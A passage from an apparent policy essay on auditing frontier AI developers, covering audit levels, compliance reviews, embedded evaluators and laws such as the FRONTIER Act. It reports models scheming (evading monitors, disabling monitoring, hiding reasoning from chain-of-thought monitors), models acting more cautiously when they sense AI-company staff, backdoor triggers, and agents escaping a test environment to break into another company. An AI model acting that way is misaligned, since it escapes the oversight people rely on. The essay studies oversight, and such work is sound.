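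At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. They would use records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, test the chips for tampering, make unannounced inspections and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Several teams would work separately, so that corrupting one would not be enough to compromise the audit. They could conclude that nobody could have taken the weights unnoticed, even with the managers' help, except by an entirely new technique. The paper compares this to arms treaty inspections, and suggests that the United States and China might one day need such audits to trust each other's promises about AI.

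The two highest levels are out of reach mainly because auditors cannot yet establish that they have seen everything. They can inspect every system on a list without learning whether the list is complete. Somebody can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an engineer can disable a safeguard in a moment. To rule out such events, auditors would need to keep checking a nearly complete account of the company's computing. Cryptographic methods can prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but they still need too much computing power to be practical at this scale. A related method for confidential testing had worked only on small models not in commercial use. Auditors with this much access would also see most of the company's secrets, so confidentiality is harder to protect at the higher levels.

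Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These recommendations are modest compared with the rest of their proposal, because neither level is likely to detect deliberate fraud. Such audits would still be useful if, as seems likely, companies break promises more often through haste than through conspiracy.

### Auditing the whole company, and letting findings expire

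Most outside tests of AI examine one model at a time. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a sound result about one model can give a false impression of the company. A company usually has many models, so an auditor may examine the well-behaved public one while engineers use a riskier one internally. Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in a single conversation may help with the same project when someone divides it among several conversations. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model can make it fairly safe to use.

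The claim about weights is another example. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, while leaving the machines that store the weights exposed. An auditor who tested only the public service would miss this and report excellent security. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

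They therefore want lead auditors to combine evidence about the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and how people make decisions. Records of hardware use could reveal a training run the company had not mentioned, and interviews could show that staff routinely ignore a rule that looks strict on paper.

The incidents of summer 2026 strengthened this part of the case. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that problems such as the break-in at Hugging Face arose well before the model was finished, so tests of the finished model could not have caught them. Apollo adds that a dangerous model might do its worst damage inside the company before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Catching this would depend on the company's monitoring and on how its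 staff respond to warnings.

A correct finding can also become wrong within a week if the company gives the model a new tool, relaxes a filter or moves the weights to another data centre. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and want the finding to lapse when one of them changes materially. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they occurred, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. Aviation already has a version of this rule, under which an organisation must apply to have its approval amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

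It is hard to decide which changes are material, and there is no consensus for AI. If every small update cancelled a finding, the leading companies would almost never have a valid one. But companies would have a reason to call every update small if they decided which ones counted. The auditor probably has to list the conditions that would cancel a finding while the audit is still under way and nobody knows which ones will prove inconvenient.

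### Compliance reviews against a company's own rules

A full audit needs agreed standards, and AI has few of them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest starting with the standards companies have written for themselves, by having an outside reviewer check whether a company is following its own safety framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

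The reviewer first has to turn the framework's general language into things they can check. A promise to protect weights against criminal gangs, for example, might become a list of controls, such as a record of everyone who opens the files and an alarm for unusually large transfers. The reviewer then looks for evidence that each control exists and works. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence: how the company says it governs itself, what its procedures require, what staff do in practice, and what the technical systems show.

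The proposed audit options vary widely in strength. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts and public documents, the company announces that a review took place, and no release has to wait for the result. In the comprehensive version, the accountants work with technical experts every year and use all four kinds of evidence. The company publishes a summary and delays certain decisions until it complies in key areas. The minimalist version would hardly change *p* or *c*, because outsiders would learn only that a review had taken place.

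A serious review may change behaviour even before the reviewer finds anything. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told auditors about problems they had kept from senior managers. Reviews also carry risks. In one case, a former employee of Amazon's cloud business found a weakness during a security review and later used it to break into Capital One bank's systems. Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting reviewers and recording which files they open, and they think the security gains may outweigh the risks.

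The main limitation of a compliance review is that it does not assess whether the framework is any good, which would take what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review. A company that promised very little would pass easily, and one that had promised too much could rewrite its framework before the review. A compliance review is still a direct way to find out whether a company keeps its commitments, and publishing a pass would at least draw attention to what the company had promised.

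### Apollo's plan to test safety claims

Apollo Research also starts from claims, but specifies what they must be. Its concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify the developer's claims about scheming. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues. "Subversion" here means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors.

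| The developer's claim | What could show that it is false |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training exercise in which the model scored better by evading a monitor |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | A test in which it repeatedly disabled its monitoring |
| The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally | One attempt in the company's records |
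| Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion | A model that planned an attempt without showing it in its chain of thought |

The examples in the second column illustrate what the checkable claims that Cotra found missing might look like. A single log entry could refute the third claim, but verifying it is much harder because the evaluator would need records of everything the model did. Verification also depends on the fourth claim, because if a model can hide its reasoning, its record may be clean only because nobody noticed a violation.

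To check the first claim, an evaluator has to look at how the company made the model. Apollo Research calls this a training-run assessment. The evaluator examines earlier versions of the model, the exercises the company trained it on, the rewards it received and how staff responded to warning signs. Someone who tests only the finished product can see little of this.

OpenAI has agreed to try a version of the scheme. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months and examine one area for each claim. OpenAI limits their access by agreement, but Apollo may explain those limits publicly. This matters because finding no subversion in half the records is much weaker evidence than finding none in all of them. The pilot is narrower than an AAL-2 audit of the whole company, since it concerns one kind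 of danger, but it may examine that danger in more depth.

### Conditions for evaluators inside companies

Within a week of Amodei's September essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter on how companies should treat such evaluators. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Brundage, and the heads of several organisations that evaluate AI. They set five conditions:

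- **Independence.** Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company takes in more than one evaluation organisation, covering different risks, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with employees.
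- **Openness.** Evaluators can speak promptly to the board and can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. The company may remove material only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Unflattering findings do not expose evaluators to vengeful lawsuits or cost them their funding.
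- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who assess similar risks, and can talk to staff privately. Exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Under the fifth condition, evaluators can ask for the same access as the company's own risk team, instead of making a vague demand for "enough". If the risk team can read a log, the evaluator should be able to read it too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends the same standard, along with continuous work and detailed public reports at least every three months. But equal access helps only if the risk team itself has good access, and managers could be withholding information from that team.

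The letter states principles, while the Forum's AEF-1 standard provides terms that a company and an evaluator can put in a contract. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the standard covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and the limits on access and publication. It forbids payment that depends on the result, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on the company, and lets them choose their own measures and success criteria. The Forum's letter lists three early uses of AEF-1: by METR in its spring 2026 study of four companies, by Transluce, and by SecureBio.

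AEF-1 sets standards for evaluators' work, which helps readers judge how far to trust an evaluation. It does not specify how well a company must protect its model weights or how much risk from a model is acceptable, so auditors still have to find those standards in the company's own framework, the law or good industry practice.

### Box-ticking, scarce auditors and immature methods

Responsible Care's certificates illustrate the fear that audits will become paperwork exercises. Once companies know what auditors measure, they have a reason to improve those measures instead of the underlying safety. Brundage and colleagues treat this as a central problem. They would keep an audit's goals fixed but let auditors choose the methods and change them as models change. They also recommend the approach used in penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their own systems. A tester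 who reaches a model's weights has disproved the claim that they are secure, however complete the paperwork. This answers the concern well for security, where success is easy to recognise, but less well for governance. Letting auditors choose their methods also makes it easier for them to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want a supervisory body that could repeat some audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would need legal powers to be fully effective.

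The shortage of auditors could be harder to fix quickly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to files, since nobody can make sense of a million documents alone. Brundage and colleagues reply that one lead auditor could assemble specialists from several organisations, and that universities have many researchers who could train for the work. They note that strong demand eventually produced enough laboratories to test consumer products. The same process may be too slow for AI, and they warn that demanding more audits than auditors can carry out would encourage corner-cutting. The shortage also varies by subject, since many firms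 already know how to test whether a company protects its files, but far fewer people can tell whether a model is scheming.

The most serious objection is that nobody yet has reliable methods for answering some of the most important questions. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he said.

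Apollo Research argues that evaluators need to look inside the model, because a deceptive model that notices a test could behave well until the test is over. How much this access helps is partly an empirical question. Chiodo would instead sample the model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Steinhardt replies that such sampling does not let evaluators anticipate new problems.

This objection weakens some audits much more than others. An auditor doesn't need to solve the problem of deceptive models to find out who can copy the weights. But if a company claims that its model would never turn against it, even the best auditor may currently be able to say only that they looked hard and found nothing.

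## The case for giving audits legal force

When an audit is voluntary, the company decides what the auditor may examine, whether to act on the findings, and whether to end or renew the contract. Supporters of mandatory audits argue that this leaves the company in control of its own oversight, however skilled and honest the auditor may be.

The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face shows how a company can limit an audit that it has no legal duty to allow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a testing environment and got into Hugging Face's computers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions that the two sides had agreed beforehand. They could not query the main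 model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them in voluntarily, but nobody could have made it answer further questions.

Voluntary audits also tend to miss the companies that most need them, because careless companies have more reason to decline. Careful companies have little to fear from an audit and may improve their reputation, but they take on delays and legal exposure that companies declining audits avoid. A law would impose both burdens on every company it covers. That would answer much of the complaint that audits let rivals release first, as long as the law covers those rivals too.

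### How a weak audit can do harm

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that audits without clear standards can leave the public worse off. Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to appear accountable without being so. It falsely reassures people, and lawmakers who believe somebody is already checking may have less reason to adopt stronger remedies. Goodman and Trehu want rules that specify who conducts an audit, what it covers, which standard applies and what follows from the result.

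A weak audit can give false reassurance when people mistake it for a strict one. Suppose half of all companies keep their safety promises, and a weak audit passes 95 per cent of those companies and 90 per cent of the others. Someone who hears that a company passed should raise their confidence that it keeps its promises from 50 to only 51 per cent. If they wrongly assume that the audit would have passed only 10 per cent of the companies that break their promises, they will be about 90 per cent confident.

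In 2021, the hiring-software company HireVue announced that an outside audit had found its assessments fair. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, found that the audit covered one narrow use of the software and did not examine the products that critics had attacked, such as those that analysed applicants' faces.

Legally requiring audits is not enough by itself, because a company can meet the requirement with an audit that misses serious problems. A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy practices every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had acquired data about millions of its users.

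### A public body over the auditors

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors (2022) therefore pay more attention to how the law organises audits than to whether it requires them. In *Outsider Oversight*, they compare audits in finance, environmental protection and health care, and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. They focus particularly on auditors the company has not hired, such as academics and journalists. These outsiders can ask unwelcome questions, but they usually lack access, and a company can retaliate. In August 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising.

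Their proposals would take away most of the company's control. A national system for reporting incidents would show auditors where to look. A public oversight board would accredit auditors and supervise their work. Auditors would have legal protection and a right of access that did not depend on the company's goodwill, and the company would have to respond to their findings.

Finance offers some evidence that supervising auditors works. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments refused to admit its inspectors, so only some foreign auditors of these companies faced inspection. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported a greater number of serious weaknesses in clients'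 financial controls. This is encouraging for Raji's proposal, although the board's inspectors had detailed accounting standards to apply and a board for AI would have to develop many of its own.

### What the rules require

No law now in force in California, New York or the European Union requires a general outside audit of a frontier AI company. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require one.

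| Rule | Disclosure | Outside audit | Access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new model; serious incidents to the state within 15 days | None | None for auditors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | None | None for auditors | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
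| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mostly to regulators, including technical documents and serious incidents | No general duty; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | The AI Office can demand access to a model | In force for these models since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework, model reports and redacted audit reports; serious incidents to the government within 72 hours | Yearly for large companies, continuous for the largest | Auditors may see records, systems and staff | A bill before the House |

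California's SB 53 makes companies' promises more credible by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The framework has to describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit of whether the company follows it. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, so the state depends largely on whistleblowers to learn of a breach. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

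Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. An AI system can therefore escape its developer's control and break into another company without the developer having to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same design. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

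The European Union relies more on the regulator. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the AI Office cannot tell from a company's documents whether it has complied, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. The company cannot keep the regulator out simply by ending a contract, and if it refuses access it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

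The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the European law. Its safety chapter calls for qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office and may publish only a summary, so the public may learn much less than the regulator.

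### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would require two kinds of audit. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the compliance auditor would need to show basic competence but would not need a licence.

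If a company claims to have tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, the yearly auditor would ask whether the company ran the test it promised in its framework. The verifier would also ask whether the test was any good and whether the company's safeguards were strong enough given the result.

The bill would weaken each power that lets a company control a voluntary audit. The auditor would have a right to all the records, systems and staff reasonably needed for the audit, and a verifier would have to describe any important limits on its access. A very large company could probably change verifiers, but it would still have to have one. Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold it from the government. The company would then have 14 days to explain its response,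 and the verifier would have another week to say whether the response was adequate.

A company could still reject the verifier's advice. The fines for very large developers apply to failures such as refusing access or not filing a report, but not directly to refusing a recommended fix, although later regulations could make some fixes compulsory. If the danger were imminent, the verifier would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

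The bill would also require companies to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

The proposed fines are small compared with what a company might gain. In the earlier hypothetical, a company gained three months and $1 billion by skipping a test. The bill allows up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 90 days would bring a fine of at most $90 million, far less than the gain even if discovery were certain. Under the European rule, a company with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of discovery were above two in three. An audit law with modest fines therefore relies mostly on raising *p*, the chance of discovery, and on the customers, staff and investors a company might lose once the public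 knew.

The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But Congress was moving slowly, and by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

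### Amodei's outline

In November 2026, Amodei went further than the bill in some respects. His outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, and has suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

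The pause would give auditors time to finish, though it would be just long enough for the six-to-eight-week internal reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe and generally too short for an AAL-2 audit. Without the power to block a release, auditors can only embarrass a company that has already decided to go ahead. That power also makes mistakes more harmful, since a wrong finding could keep a useful and safe model off the market. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this harm by reserving suspension for imminent catastrophic risk, but by the time a risk is clearly imminent, it may be too late to act.

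### New York City's audit law

New York City already requires a much simpler kind of AI audit. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor compare how it treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

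For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them, less than 5 per cent, and only 13 had posted notices for applicants.

The 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's judgement. An employer who gives the software's score slightly less weight than an interview can decide that the law does not apply, and need not tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, used the software in an exempt way or used none.

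Publishing an audit can also be riskier than publishing nothing. If the summary shows that a tool selects far fewer women than men, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it as evidence of discrimination. An employer who publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city notices. The fines start small but can reach $1,500 a day, or more than half a million dollars for a year of unlawful use, so the weakness was the low chance of being caught rather than the size of the penalty.

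In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the city's enforcement was weak. Its consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants seldom know how an employer uses software to judge them, so they have little basis for a complaint. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential cases. If all of those were real violations, the city had missed about 94 per cent of them.

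The FRONTIER Act would avoid some of these failures. It would identify companies by their computing power, spending and revenue, which are harder to reinterpret to escape the law than the weight a manager gives to a score. It would also create a public list of large developers, so anyone could see which ones had failed to publish an audit. It would still need officials who notice when a published audit is poor.

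### When self-policing works

The best evidence on what makes companies keep voluntary promises may again come from pollution regulation. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

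Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor past records were significantly less likely to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's wish to behave well but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

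This result gives both sides some support. It suggests that a voluntary promise can be worth something, and that threatening a company may produce a promise it doesn't intend to keep. But the promises worked best where inspectors already visited regularly, and the White House Accord has no regular inspections. The result also suggests that the companies with the worst records are the least suited to self-regulation, so a system that works for a careful AI company could fail for a careless one.

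The comparison has limits. Regulators did not choose which sites to watch closely at random, so those sites may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully measure. Air inspectors also had settled rules and well-tested instruments, which an inspector checking whether a model deceives its developer would lack.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic and OpenAI can afford compliance departments, their staff know the evaluators, and their current practices are likely to become the model for any official standard. A smaller company with a different and perhaps safer approach might have to imitate its larger rivals to pass an audit.

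This objection is weak if it rests on the cost of audits, at least for the FRONTIER Act. A company that only just qualifies as large spends about $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add 0.3 per cent. The power to block or delay releases is more worrying, because a company with one model is less likely to survive a long delay than a company with ten. Whoever writes the standards will also have considerable influence over who can meet them. Lawmakers probably can't remove these dangers, but they can reduce them by exempting small companies and by keeping the leading ones from dominating the bodies that set standards.

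Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather have courts discipline companies through product liability than have a system of government approval. Constantin also notes that strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability has the advantage of leaving companies free to find the cheapest way to be safe, and it does not require an official to decide in advance which tests are good.

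Under liability law, victims can sue only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to the company. A company that skipped a safety test but caused no harm would pay nothing. For the worst disasters, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, so its owners would not bear the full cost of the risk they took. Liability therefore works best for frequent, moderate injuries, and the case for mandatory audits is strongest for rare, enormous ones, so a country could sensibly have both.

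### Freezing bad standards into law

Local Law 144 also shows how a law can lock in a poor measure. Its audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, but they need not check whether the tool identifies good workers or disadvantages older or disabled applicants. An employer can therefore comply while using a tool that is useless and unfair in ways the audit does not cover.

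Frontier AI changes much faster than hiring software, so the danger is probably greater. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If engineers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the threshold should fall. But the bill would let officials raise the threshold and not lower it, even though it directs them to consider improvements in efficiency. A company could then have a very capable model that the law didn't cover.

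The standard for verifiers has the opposite problem, because it is so flexible that two honest experts could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. They would have to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to measure either precisely, and a company will usually be more optimistic about the benefits than its critics.

Supporters of the bill can reply that it requires audits but leaves most methods open. Applicants for a verifier's licence would propose their own methods, and would lose the licence if those methods became obsolete. Officials would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. This reply is good on testing methods but weak on the computing threshold. Congress could solve that problem by letting officials both raise and lower the threshold.

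### Who watches the government's evaluators

Giving audits legal force gives power to officials, who have their own interests. The American government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

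Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both views have some merit, but the centre already lacked a permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, which led members of Congress to ask why. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Government standards and findings do little to help outsiders decide whether to trust a company if the government keeps them secret.

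The centre's budget is also a constraint. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Paying for one AAL-2 audit at each of five leading companies would use half of that, at the minimum estimate of $1 million per audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that one proposed framework would constrain companies only as much as the centre's capacity allows, because they could release a model if the centre missed its deadline.

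These problems strengthen the case for Raji's separate oversight board, preferably with its own income and with members whom a president cannot easily dismiss. The FRONTIER Act offers less protection, because its chief regulator would be an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, who serves the president. However, private verifiers would do most of the examining, and state attorneys general could receive reports and sue companies. An administration that wanted to protect a company would therefore not control everyone who could examine or sue it.

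According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would in return stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports, and is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This would spare companies from following many different rules. But if federal officials licensed lenient verifiers, California could not respond by requiring stricter ones.

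### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from auditing the same company twice. Suppose evaluators invited by a company find that it follows its safety framework, and the EU's AI Office then uses its legal powers to examine the same model over the same period. If the Office repeatedly found serious problems that the company had withheld from the invited evaluators, voluntary access would be inadequate. If the Office investigated thoroughly and found little new, the case for compulsion would be weaker. The comptroller's review of 32 employers is a good precedent because it tested the regulator as well as the companies.

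Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access at a time when both have strong reasons to look responsible, but nobody yet knows whether either would renew that access after a report that delayed a major release or hurt its share price. Several renewals after such reports would be good evidence that voluntary audits can last, while a single abrupt expulsion would be fairly strong evidence against it.

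Statistics will be less useful than they were for chemical plants, because there are only about five leading AI companies and their circumstances differ greatly. Legislators will probably have to decide on the basis of a few cases. Waiting for better cases is risky, since the clearest proof that voluntary audits had failed would be a disaster that a compulsory audit could have prevented.

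## How much access to the model an audit needs

The FRONTIER Act would create a legal right to whatever an audit reasonably needs, but that right is only useful if people agree on what an audit needs. Companies have usually offered outsiders black-box access to the model, while many auditors want to look inside it. The access an audit needs depends on the questions it covers, because some are easy to answer from outside the model and others may be impossible to answer that way.

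### What outputs can prove

Black-box access can be enough to prove that a model will do something dangerous. If an auditor gets one accurate set of instructions for growing a pathogen from the model, the company can no longer claim that it always refuses such requests.

It is much harder to prove that a model will not do something. An auditor who asks *n* questions and gets no dangerous answers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 harmless answers, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 dangerous answers if users asked 100 million such questions. This limit holds only for questions like the auditor's, and somebody trying to misuse the model would look for stranger ones.

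In 2024, Stephen Casper and 20 co-authors argued that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs. Apollo Research, which helped write the paper, says in its short summary, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that looking inside a model can also show why it behaves as it does, which justifies more confidence in a claim that the model is safe.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, make the argument in more detail in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They point out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on how skilfully they choose them. They add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in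 one ordinary prompt in a billion, an auditor who sends a million ordinary prompts has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off the backdoor.

Grey-box access makes rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An auditor who sees the probability of each possible word can get the rate from a single try. Long answers are harder to measure this way, because the model can word the same dangerous advice in many different ways.

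With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's gradients to search for prompts that might break a safeguard, rather than guessing. The gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output. The auditor can also look for internal patterns associated with lying. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods exposed dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. They consider this the riskiest kind of access to grant, since someone could use gradients and activations to reconstruct parts of the model.

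This is a good argument that questioning a model cannot reveal some faults. It does not show how many audits depend on finding such faults, or whether an auditor who cannot look inside the model could compensate by asking more questions.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied this by varying three of the auditor's resources together: how far into a model it can see, how many queries it can make, and how much computing capacity it has. Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns to do the audit from examples with known answers. The number of adjustable values in the probe represents computing capacity.

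At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the raw scores or word probabilities behind that output, and further levels add the model's internal layers (the successive stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of resources 64 times and mapped which combinations performed equally well.

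In the first task, the auditor estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The gap can range from 0 to 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort cases into two classes as a lender's software might sort applicants. The probe had between four and 100 queries to estimate the gap. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

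The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor needs only the outputs to measure it. Audits under New York City's hiring law compare selection rates in much the same way, so they probably don't need access to the software's internals either.

In the other two tasks, the auditor has to tell dishonest answers from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues score this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect sorting scores 1.

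Even when a probe has a high AUROC, most of the answers it flags as lies can be honest. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 93 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 7 per cent of honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, then out of 100,000 answers the probe would correctly flag 93 and wrongly flag about 7,000.

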